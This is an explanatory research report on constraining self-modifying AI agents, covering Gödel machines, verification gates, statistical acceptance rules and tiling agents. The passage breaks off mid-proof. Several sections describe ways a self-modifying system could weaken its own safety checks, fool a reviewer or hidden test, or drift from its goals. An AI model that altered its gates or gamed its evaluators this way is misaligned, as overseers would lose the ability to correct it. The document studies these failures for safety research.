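# Constraining self-modifying agents to changes their current version can roughly understand

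## What it means to limit self-modification to understandable changes

Self-modification is any lasting change that a system makes to its own code, concepts, goals, way of learning or weights (the numbers a trained neural network computes with). Building a replacement for itself also counts. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, worry about self-modification because a system that can change itself can also change whatever made it safe. Some of them have suggested that such a system should make only changes that its present version can roughly understand and predict. This report calls that requirement the comprehension rule.

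The successor is the version of the system that exists after a change. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. Under the comprehension rule, the gate accepts a change only if the current version can give a roughly correct account of what the change does and how the successor will behave.

### A program that replaces its own search routine

A program that often looks up names in a list of a million might read from the top until it finds a match, which can take a million comparisons. The program may replace this search routine if it can state what the new routine does and where its behavior will differ from the old one's.

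Suppose the candidate is binary search, which looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. The program can describe how the new routine will behave. On an alphabetical list, it will find the same names in about twenty comparisons. Where a name occurs twice, the old routine always returned the upper copy, and the new one may return either. On a list that is out of order, the new routine can miss a name that is there. This account is rough, since it does not list the names that binary search would miss. The gate still accepts the change, because the account covers the kinds of case in which the two routines differ and the program can act on it by sorting the list first.

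Now suppose the candidate is a small neural network, trained on past searches, that predicts a name's position in the list. It is correct in all ten thousand test searches and faster than binary search. But the program cannot determine how the network makes its predictions or which names would cause errors, so the gate rejects the network, even though it may well be the better routine.

Several other precautions resemble the comprehension rule but don't require the program to understand its changes. An engineering manual, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), recommends that production systems treat changes to their own weights as out of scope. A similar ban on new search routines would exclude even those the program understood, leaving it to read from the top of its list forever. *pondering invariants for selfmods* suggests keeping change gradual, for instance by running a new component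 on a slow clock at first or installing it in only a few copies of the system. The neural network could be introduced that way, handling one search in a thousand and then one in a hundred, without the program needing to know what it does. *ai self modification amplifies risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would have a responsible person sign a readable "change-intent" document before any change to weights, logic or policy goes live. That scheme relies on the signer's understanding, and the program may have none. A designer could combine any of these precautions with the comprehension rule.

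### Why the rule appeals

The rule is meant to guard against value drift, a gradual change in what a system pursues that its earlier versions would not have approved. The argument for it starts with a version that somebody has judged acceptable. If that version can foresee that a change would make its successor do things it now rejects, it will refuse the change. The successor should therefore keep whatever made the original acceptable, and it can apply the same test to its own successor.

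*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises a closely related argument. Each of its idealised agents has a policy, which maps everything that has happened so far to a next action, and a utility function, which scores how well things are going. The agent can rewrite either at any time and in any way. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

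Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it predicts and scores the future. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification predicts its later actions from its present policy, π₁. An agent that anticipates those effects predicts its action at a later step t from πₜ, the policy it will have at that step. Either agent could score the predicted future with its current utility function or with the one it would have by then. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and scores them with its current utility function. A chess agent of that kind predicts that it would stop trying to win after the edit, gives that future a lower score, and doesn't use the bug. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt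 and colleagues extended this to all optimal policies, allowing for modifications that make no real difference to behaviour.

This is good support for the rule's logic but weaker support for using it in practice, because the agents in the proofs compute the expected value of every possible self-modification. The theorem doesn't cover agents that only roughly understand their changes.

### What the argument assumes

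The argument works only if the agent's current version is acceptable. "Harmless", in the result above, means harmless by the agent's own utility function. An agent with a bad utility function would guard it just as carefully, and would reject a repair for the same reason that the chess agent rejects the bug. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares such a system to a serial killer, who does not necessarily become kinder by becoming more intelligent and disciplined, and probably becomes more dangerous. The comprehension rule can at best preserve what is already there, so someone still has to get the first version right, or close to it.

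The argument also assumes that if a system understands a change, it will see how the change affects its goals. Suppose the search program also uses its search routine to check each command it receives against a list of forbidden commands. This list is unsorted because people add new entries at the bottom. The program knows that binary search can miss entries in an unsorted list, but it may not connect that fact with the forbidden commands. If it doesn't, it will accept the change to binary search, which it understands in every ordinary sense, and then carry out commands that it used to refuse.

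Sometimes even a thorough study of an edit would not be enough to predict its effects. *Can We Align a Self-Improving AGI?* describes an aligned system that becomes more capable and so reaches environments that neither it nor its researchers could reach before. Those environments may then shift its goals in ways nobody could have predicted. Predicting such a shift might require exploring those environments first.

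TsviBT makes a more radical objection in *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*. The post argues that a highly capable mind gets its knowledge through deep change, which reworks even the parts an observer would have taken for its fixed architecture. In this view, most properties do not survive such change, and goals survive only if something actively preserves them. One reader replied that even an extremely capable mind would hardly find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself completely, and the question remains unsettled. If TsviBT is right, a system would have to understand both the edit it is considering and what preserves its goals.

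A system could test a change before adopting it. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) mentions three ways: analysing the change without running it, running it in an isolated copy, and using a model to predict its consequences. Each helps only as far as the model is faithful and the criterion for judging the test is sound. For the search program, an isolated copy would expose the problem only if somebody, or the program itself, included a forbidden command in the tests.

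### What any version of the rule must settle

The rule has no standard statement. The condition in Everitt and colleagues is the most exact of the related conditions. Hibbard quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a stricter one, in which a system may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function. Q Home (2025), in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, proposes a chain of AI models in which each is similar to the one before it and cannot deceive it. Kaarel, in notes that include *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, imagines people growing vastly more capable, perhaps forever, through steps that mostly look legitimate beforehand, but denies that a path is fine just because each step looks reasonable.

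These statements differ so much because they reflect different, often unstated choices about what counts as a change, what counts as understanding one, how rough the understanding may be, and who checks.

Changes to code and weights are the most obvious kinds of self-modification. Koch sorts the targets of self-modification by depth: a local rule, then a control rule or the mechanism that revises other rules, then the criterion that judges revisions. In the search program, these might be a stored shortcut, the procedure that invents new search routines, and the standard that the routine with the fewest comparisons wins. Deeper changes have longer-lasting effects because they affect how the system will make and correct later changes. Changing the criterion also raises the question of what should judge that change. If the old criterion does, it still governs the system in a sense; otherwise,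 someone has to specify another criterion.

A list of only behavioural changes would miss the most important ones. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent able to edit what it can represent, how it updates, or which edits it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while making later correction less effective. So the list should include changes to the gate itself and to the system's ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world and itself. If the program's concept of a "command" narrows, an unchanged list of forbidden commands will cover less.

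It is less clear whether learning counts as self-modification. When an outside trainer adjusts a model's weights, Koch says, the model is modified but does not modify itself. If "the system" includes both the model and its training machinery, the same event can count as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because an agent that runs an ordinary learning algorithm follows one fixed policy, which already specifies how it will act after every possible history. A definition must also settle whether creating a new system counts. A program that may not edit its own code can still write a better program and hand the work over to it, so a rule that covers only edits is easy to get around.

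In the weakest sense, understanding a change means correctly predicting what the successor will do, and in the strictest sense it means having a proof. An intermediate standard is being able to explain why the change has the effects it has. This takes more than following each detail, since, as Q Home notes elsewhere, a person can understand every instruction in a piece of code and still have no model of the whole. Koch's distinction between blind and reflexive modification adds another condition. A modification is reflexive only if the system's representation of what it is changing, or of how it is changing it, helps to cause the modification. A program that writes an accurate report on each new routine but then installs whichever is fastest does not meet this condition, because the report does not affect its choice. An experimenter could check for such an effect by corrupting the report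 and seeing whether the decision changes.

How roughly the current version may understand a change matters because the gate's mistakes accumulate. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) defines δₙ as the chance that a gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ as the chance that it accepts a safe one. If δₙ stays at 1 in 100, the gate has about a 37 percent chance of stopping a hundred unsafe proposals in a row, and almost no chance of stopping a thousand. Over an endless series of steps, safety requires the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, and continued improvement requires the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite. Otherwise, the system will either accept an unsafe change or eventually stop accepting changes.

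Scrivens proves that these demands pull against each other if the gate classifies changes by features that safe and unsafe ones share. In that case

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1,

so pushing the risk towards zero pushes the useful acceptances towards zero as well. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n² or any other power of n steep enough to keep the total risk finite, the total of useful acceptances is finite too. Some slower schedules escape this theorem, but a separate bound still limits them over any finite run. In a worked case with a million steps and a total risk budget of 1, the TPRₙ of a classifying gate add up to at most about 87, against about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only what it can verify. The exact figures depend on how closely safe and unsafe changes resemble each other.

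Rough understanding could be either classification or verification. If it amounts to recognising the usual signs of a good change, it is classification, and the bound applies. If it supplies reasons that rule out whole classes of harm, it is closer to verification. But verification doesn't have to involve much understanding. The simplest verifying gate in Scrivens's paper has no information about what a change is for. It accepts a change if it moves the system's parameters by less than m/L, where m is the present margin of safety and L is the fastest rate at which behaviour can vary with the parameters. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a gate of this kind accepted about 35 percent of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided the estimates of L were correct.

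The last choice is who checks the change. Read plainly, the rule gives this job to the current version, so the system that proposes a change may also approve it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends separating the two roles and warns of evaluators that share systematic blind spots. A system reviewing its own proposals is a clear case of shared blind spots. The alternative is an overseer, a person or system that judges whether another system, or a change to it, is acceptable.

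When an agent has an overseer, a limit to understandable changes has to specify whether the agent or the overseer must understand them. Arbital's *Understandability principle* concerns human understanding of at least some parts of an AI's thought processes. Its more controversial companion, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "effability principle", holds that people are safer the better they understand the inner structure of how their AI thinks. Interpretability research serves the same purpose by trying to work out from a trained network's internals what it represents and why it acts as it does. But an outsider's access to a system can differ from the system's access to itself. For example, an engineer can read a configuration file that the agent does not represent at all. According to Koch, designers can often inspect and alter current AI systems at the level of weights and code, but nobody has established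 that many of these systems represent their own workings at that level.

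## The Gödel machine, which accepts only changes it can prove useful

A proof is the strongest evidence that a gate could require. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its own gate, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. According to Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, self-referential designs like this one were not meant to be practical, though language models' skill with code may soon change that. The design shows what happens to the comprehension rule when it requires certainty instead of rough understanding.

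### How the machine works

The machine starts with two pieces of software that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and it need not be a good one. A proof searcher looks for rewrites worth making. The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it may assume without proof. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, the axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
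- what actions cost and which inputs count as rewards
- whatever the designer knows about how the environment reacts, which may be only that it follows some computable probability distribution
- the machine's own initial code
- the utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.

The Gödel machine's code can contain a complete description of itself, using the same trick that lets some programs print their own text.

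The searcher runs many small programs, each of which tries to write a proof. Programs that seem more likely to succeed get more time, and the time allowed doubles each round. A program can add a line to its proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something it has observed in the machine's memory. These operations can't add an invalid step, so checking a finished proof is trivial.

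Along with the proof, the small program writes a candidate to replace the machine's present software. The gate accepts the candidate only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. For some time t₁ that has not yet arrived, this theorem states that

u(switch to the candidate at t₁) > u(keep running the present software at t₁),

where u is expected utility. A checking routine confirms that there is still time before t₁, waits for that moment, and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may then overwrite everything except a few parts that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

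Some target theorems have short proofs, because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may easily be worth the moment it takes to install. Small rewrites also tend to be easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should set off now, and work out the details of the route later.

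### What "globally optimal" leaves out

Schmidhuber proves that every change the machine accepts is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than continuing to search, given the machine's utility function, axioms and searcher. The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the present software might go on to do, including finding a better candidate later. If waiting for that candidate were worth more, the theorem would be false and the machine should not be able to prove it. The successor need not be the best possible program, and if the searcher is weak, a change can meet this standard without being very good.

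The left-hand side likewise covers everything the successor will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber cites this when people ask what stops a later change from being destructive. It also makes the proof difficult, because a successor may itself rely on proofs, and a system cannot in general prove that an equally strong prover is reliable.

A proof can also lead to a false conclusion if the axioms contain a mistake. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they have to be true as well. If they describe a cliff edge as solid ground, the machine can prove that it should install a routine that walks off the cliff. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that proof-based frameworks leave open whether a learner that has modified itself will still generalise to new cases.

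Nothing specially protects the proof requirement from the machine's own changes. In Schmidhuber's example, the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, so the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. Every change up to that point has been proved useful, but the successor no longer requires such proofs. A designer who wants the requirement to last would have to write its survival into the utility function or prevent the machine from modifying the code that enforces it.

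### Proving a change useful without understanding it

According to *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, proofs establish that a theorem is true and help people understand why. The Gödel machine needs a proof only to establish that a theorem is true.

Mathematicians, too, sometimes settle for verifying a proof without fully understanding it. In 2022 a team under Johan Commelin finished checking a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The team even simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Commelin reported that he could see only two steps ahead. Computational Complexity (2026) described how, by September 2026, researchers writing about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow were using Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable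 way.

The same thing can happen with a change to a program. Suppose the program that looks up names tests its candidate neural network on all million names in the list, and the network gives the right position every time. A Gödel machine may use observations as lines in a proof, so it could prove that the network makes no mistakes on this list without understanding how the network works. If understanding a change only means predicting what the successor will do, this proof is enough while the list stays the same. Once somebody adds a name, the proof no longer applies, and the program cannot predict what the network will do, though it can still predict what binary search will do because it understands why binary search works.

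A target theorem may contain even less information than this. It compares two totals, so a machine could prove that its successor will collect more reward without being able to predict any particular action the successor will take. The comprehension rule requires an account of what the change does, which a Gödel machine need not have.

A system can also roughly understand a change without being able to prove anything about it. The name-searching program accepted binary search based on a short description. In this respect, rough understanding is a much weaker requirement than proof. The program could follow every step of binary search and still miss its effect on the forbidden commands. A Gödel machine with true axioms, and a utility function that counts obeying a forbidden command as a heavy loss, could not miss this effect, because it would have to prove that the change increases total utility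 with that loss included.

### Why no automatic gate can avoid both errors

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change for all programs. In their model an agent is any program, and an update replaces the current program p with another program q. A score J(p), which may be uncomputable, represents how good p really is. The gate V reads the code of p and q, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, so that V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts every improvement.

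The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and suppose somebody proposes a q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and then works against the verdict:

- if V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0
- if V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. The program q can refer to itself because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it. The argument extends to any score that depends only on what programs do, provided some program scores higher than another.

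Nobody would install q for its own sake, but Moser and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of a familiar problem, in which whatever proposes updates has learned to predict the reviewer. Even with a perfect understanding of q, the gate would have no correct verdict to return.

Weakening the requirement on the gate doesn't help much. Suppose it only has to pick one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any. The first entry on the list can be a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if the gate doesn't, and the rest can be copies of p. The gate then either picks a program that isn't an improvement or misses the only one that is. A gate that uses coin flips also fails. If it gave the right verdict with probability at least two thirds on every pair, an ordinary program could compute its probability of acceptance by going through all the possible flips, and accept whenever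 that probability was at least one half. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible.

Hiding the gate's code prevents a proposer from writing q on purpose, but q still exists, and the proposer can learn about the gate by trial and error. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a hidden test that uses one of N tasks, where each of N candidates can do a different task. Any one candidate has a 1 in N chance of passing, but if the proposer submits them all to the same test, one is certain to pass.

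The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. Lu gives a separate reason why a gate may need outside information. Suppose people might have either of two goals, no output satisfies both, and the system cannot tell from the information available to it which goal they have. A gate that must be sound in both cases then cannot accept anything, so someone has to supply the goal, though once may be enough.

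A gate can easily be sound alone, by rejecting every change, or complete alone, by accepting every change. The Gödel machine's gate is sound if its axioms are true, and it is more useful than one that rejects everything. Moser and colleagues show that any sound gate that relies on proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. Under their simple score, proving that program q scores higher than program p can require proving that p never stops, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

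A better proof searcher would not remove this limit. Lu ran an experiment on repairing small programs that combine eight inputs with AND, OR and XOR. One search policy tried candidates blindly, while another remembered each counterexample from the checker and skipped the candidates it ruled out. When both policies could edit every operation, the second needed about 10 checks on average instead of 1,094, but both could reach the same 2,187 target behaviours. With narrower permissions, only 81 were reachable, however good the search. Likewise, a faster proof search would help a Gödel machine find provable improvements sooner, but would not let it accept improvements it cannot prove useful.

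### What a time limit restores, and what it misses

The impossibility depends on allowing programs to run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by adding limits. The gate considers at most B proposals, allows a fixed number of steps to generate each, and runs each candidate for at most T steps. It accepts the first candidate that scores higher within those limits. This procedure always finishes, accepts only improvements in the bounded score, and finds one if the proposals include any.

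The limits also make the contrary program q harmless. The gate runs each candidate for up to T steps, so the gate itself takes more than T steps. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself therefore cannot finish in time and scores 0.

But these guarantees concern the bounded score, and the true score can move the other way. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that shows this. With six tasks, it runs as follows:

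| Version | Correct within the time limit (bounded score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast but leaves the agent unable to do another task. Every update registers as a gain at the gate, yet after three updates the agent can do half of what it could at the start. This happens without self-reference or an adversary. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-evaluating with a larger time budget, which would reveal the loss.

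Rough understanding would also reveal the loss, since anyone who read the code of p₁ would find an instruction to output a wrong answer on the last task. This is the best argument for adding comprehension to a gate that relies on scores, because a reader can notice a loss that the test would not measure, without needing a proof.

### Which error a rough gate should risk

An agent that needs only a rough understanding of a change before accepting it loses both guarantees. It rejects improvements that it cannot understand and accepts some harmful changes that it misunderstands. But it can also accept changes for which no proof is available, which include most changes to learning systems. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models and proofs a Gödel machine needs are hard to obtain for these systems.

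Such a gate can still limit how often it accepts a bad change. Taking a majority vote of repeated checks helps if their mistakes are random, but not if every check shares the same misunderstanding. In Lu's example, a single check wrongly accepts a certain candidate one time in four. A majority vote of three independent checks accepts it about 16 percent of the time, while a rule that accepts it if any of the three passes does so 58 percent of the time.

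Lu also gives a rule for comparing a candidate with the current version on m fresh tests, where each difference in score lies between −1 and 1. The gate accepts only if the average difference is greater than

τ + b + √(2 log(1/δ) / m).

Here τ is the gain the designer wants, δ is the tolerated chance of a false acceptance, and b allows for the candidate doing better in the tests than it would in real use. If there are 16 tests, each ending in a win or a loss, and δ is 5 percent and τ and b are zero, the candidate has to win at least 13. A designer who knows very little about how the tests relate to real use must choose a large b, and the gate may then accept nothing. The value of b has to come from some understanding of the change and its setting, because the tests cannot supply it.

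A cautious designer should prefer missing an improvement to accepting a harmful change. Rejecting a change leaves a working version in place, and the system can propose the change again when it understands more. An accepted harmful change persists and influences what the system proposes next. It may also damage the check that would catch later harmful changes.

This preference can be taken too far. Wu and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate and tested it on settings for a numerical integration program, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that relied on a quick screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of runs. The gate that required a certificate never did, and its final success rate was slightly higher (77.7 percent against 75.8), but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Rejecting every change also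 avoided the useless and harmful ones, but it left the success rate at 47.2 percent.

In a separate simulation, Wu and colleagues compared a gate that limits the risk of any false acceptance over a whole run with one that tests each change at the 5 percent level. The stricter gate made false acceptances in at most 0.2 percent of runs, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other, but it ended with lower performance in all four settings. Its extra caution prevented almost no harm, because nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes that had no effect.

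Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the share of accepted changes that do unacceptable damage, instead of the chance of accepting even one. They tested this on language-model agents that revise their own prompts, tools and other supporting software. When a gate accepted any update with a higher validation score, about 46 percent of accepted updates actually made the agent worse. Their gate cut this to under 3 percent, and agents using it finished with higher average scores than agents using stricter statistical gates.

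These results support some tolerance for changes that can, at worst, slightly reduce performance, but not for changes to the gate or the goal, where one false acceptance can invalidate every later check. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the error accounts out of the system's reach, and require a separate argument before anyone changes them. A Gödel machine has no such boundary and relies on its proofs for the same protection.

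Repairs to a bad goal are the exception. Missing one is unsafe, so someone outside the system needs the power to install them.

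## Tiling agents, which must trust successors they cannot predict

A Gödel machine may hand control to a successor that is better at finding proofs. Before doing so, it has to prove something about all of the successor's actions, most of which it could not have worked out itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this difficulty after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who had struggled to write about characters far more intelligent than people. In chess, for example, nobody can predict every move of a stronger player, because they could then play those moves themselves and be just as strong.

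People can still know something useful about a player stronger than themselves. When IBM's computer Deep Blue played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, its programmers could not foresee its moves. *Vingean reflection* points out that they did know how it searched through possible continuations, and that this justified their belief that it would try to win, and do so effectively.

The name-searching program can make specific predictions about binary search, because it can work out which position the new routine will return for any name. It can make only general predictions about a successor smarter than itself. Similarly, before the match, Deep Blue's programmers could have said "for every move m, if it plays m, then m is probably a strong move", but not "it will move the knight, and that is a strong move". *Vingean reflection* requires theories of self-modification to mention a successor's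 actions only inside phrases such as "for every action".

Anticipating a smarter successor therefore means knowing something that will hold whatever it does. A spectator who had watched Deep Blue win a hundred games could have made the same general statement as its programmers. But the programmers could also have said which positions it was likely to misjudge, because they knew how it evaluated positions. The comprehension rule requires the programmers' kind of knowledge, since a record of past wins doesn't show whether the computer will misjudge a new kind of position.

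Much of the work on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems would improve themselves far beyond human ability. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents reliable reasoning about future versions as one part of making such an explosion serve human interests.

### Why a prover cannot vouch for its equal

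In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to design agents that approve successors very like themselves, with similar goals, and whose successors do the same. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats, like the tiles on a floor.

Imagine an agent that reasons in a theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The agent cannot list the successor's actions, so it tries to show that all of them will be safe:

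1. If the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So if the successor takes action b, then b is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. It must prove step 2 in T, and Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out in almost every case, even though the agent already relies on T for everything it does. By the theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

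To see why, write □φ for "T proves φ", and assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. T can express a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, using the same kind of self-reference that lets a program contain its own code.
2. If T proves ψ, then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because T can check any finished proof. From these it can prove φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Since T proves □φ → φ by assumption, it also proves □ψ → φ.
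4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. T has therefore proved ψ and, by checking that proof, proves □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

This argument holds for any statement φ. For example, φ could be the statement that it is safe to delete the list of forbidden commands. If T proved step 2 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including deleting the list. A consistent T can prove step 2 only for actions that it already proves safe, and the agent can't identify those actions without knowing what its successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

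The obstacle arises when a successor will act on proofs that the current version has not seen. A Gödel machine's successor does this if it keeps looking for provably useful rewrites. Binary search does not act on proofs, so the program can prove that it finds every name on a sorted list by reasoning about the routine itself.

### A chain of theories that runs out

Although a theory cannot prove that everything it proves is true, a stronger theory can prove this about a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. Adding the same assumption about T₁ gives T₂, and adding it about T₂ gives T₃.

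An agent that uses T₃ can take step 2 for a successor that uses T₂, since T₃ includes the assumption that T₂ proves only truths. The T₂ agent can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent can still act and install fixed routines such as binary search, but it cannot approve another successor that will decide by proof.

Strength 3 therefore allows three handovers, and strength 1,000 allows a thousand. An agent that replaced itself once a second would use up a thousand handovers in about 17 minutes. Its successors might have faster hardware and better search methods, but each would be able to prove less than the agent that built it. Starting with a theory that proves all the numbered theories trustworthy only delays the problem, because the agent's successor has to use one of the numbered theories, which allows a fixed number of further handovers.

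### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but regarded them as only a partial answer to the underlying puzzles. One was an infinite descending chain of theories, in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. Each theory in their chain is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. But Fallenstein noted in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in their chain prove some false statements.

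Yudkowsky later reported a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that every endless chain of this kind has the same fault. The chain's theories are true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra objects besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system, a search that never ends can count as ending at one of the extra objects.

Yudkowsky called this result the Procrastination Theorem, after a paradox in which an agent must make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. Each day the agent can press the button or leave the job to its successor. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button. If it fully trusts its successor's proofs, it can conclude that somebody will press the button even if it does nothing today, so it does nothing. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

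*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that naive designs in one logical model either put off the task forever or run into the Löbian obstacle. A countdown would prevent the delay, since an agent would have to press the button before the count reached zero, but it would also limit the number of handovers, as the chain from T₃ to T₀ did.

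Discounting is another remedy. If pressing the button loses a tenth of its value for each day of delay, "somebody will press it eventually" no longer satisfies the goal, and the agent has a reason to press it now. A participant in the discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thought that a proof of optimal behaviour was probably possible with a discounted goal, but wondered whether anyone should want such a goal, since it makes a wonderful civilisation that dies out after some large number of steps almost as good as one that lasts forever.

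Everitt and colleagues' bound for discounted utility shows how severe this can be. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and value shrinks by a tenth per step, the total is at most 10, and everything after the first hundred steps can change it by less than 0.0003. An agent with this goal would accept almost any disaster after step 100 in exchange for a tiny gain now.

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein constructed an endless chain of theories that prove only truths by requiring each theory to prove that the next is consistent, but not that everything the next one proves is true. This weaker requirement is enough for prohibitions, because if a consistent theory proves that a program will never carry out a forbidden command, the program never will. Otherwise the program would carry one out at some particular step, and the theory would also contain a proof of this that traces the program up to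 that step, which would make the theory inconsistent.

An agent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can therefore rely on the successor's proofs that something will never happen, but not on its proofs that something will eventually happen. If the successor proves that somebody will eventually press the button, for example, no number of days without a press would contradict it. This limitation may be acceptable, since many safety requirements are prohibitions. But a successor that did nothing would satisfy every prohibition, so the agent would still need another reason to expect useful work.

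It is unclear how much this matters outside formal logic. Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method works for every program. But an agent that intends to change itself a billion times needs far more confidence in each change than everyday reasoning provides. The comprehension rule requires only rough understanding, so an agent following it may treat step 2 as a well-supported belief, which Löb's theorem does not prevent. The agent must then decide what probability to assign to that belief.

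### Trust based on expected utility

Abram Demski, who worked on tiling for years, has given up on the logical approach. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he explains that probabilistic results can be strong enough and require solutions that look less suspicious. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some would.

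They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance to modify that later self in certain specified ways, it does not prefer to. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove those properties.

Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an ordinary agent that could rewrite itself then would make its later self pay. Without that rewrite, it refuses after the coin lands heads, because paying can no longer gain it anything.

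Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Such an agent pays when the coin lands heads, without having to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its actions for all possible situations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. They do not find this very satisfying. An agent that has already fixed all its later actions doesn't need to trust anyone, but Vinge argued that an agent cannot fix the actions of a successor smarter than itself.

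Their main theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision at a time. Let m be an action that modifies the agent so that it will take action x in some later situation. Each such m has a look-alike that leaves the agent unchanged. If m is a robot resoldering its own circuits, for example, the look-alike is the robot pretending to do so. The theorem assumes that:

- taking m is worth exactly as much as taking the look-alike and later doing x anyway
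- m fixes the agent's action in only one other situation, and x is not itself a self-modification
- the agent knows that its later self will choose the action with the highest expected utility, though not which action that will be
- the agent expects this choice to be worth at least as much as the best that it could find by planning both decisions together
- the action that looks best to the later self is also the one that fits best with the best action now.

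The proof compares m with the best action that leaves the agent unchanged:

value of m
= value of (look-alike now, x later)
≤ value of (best action now, best action later)
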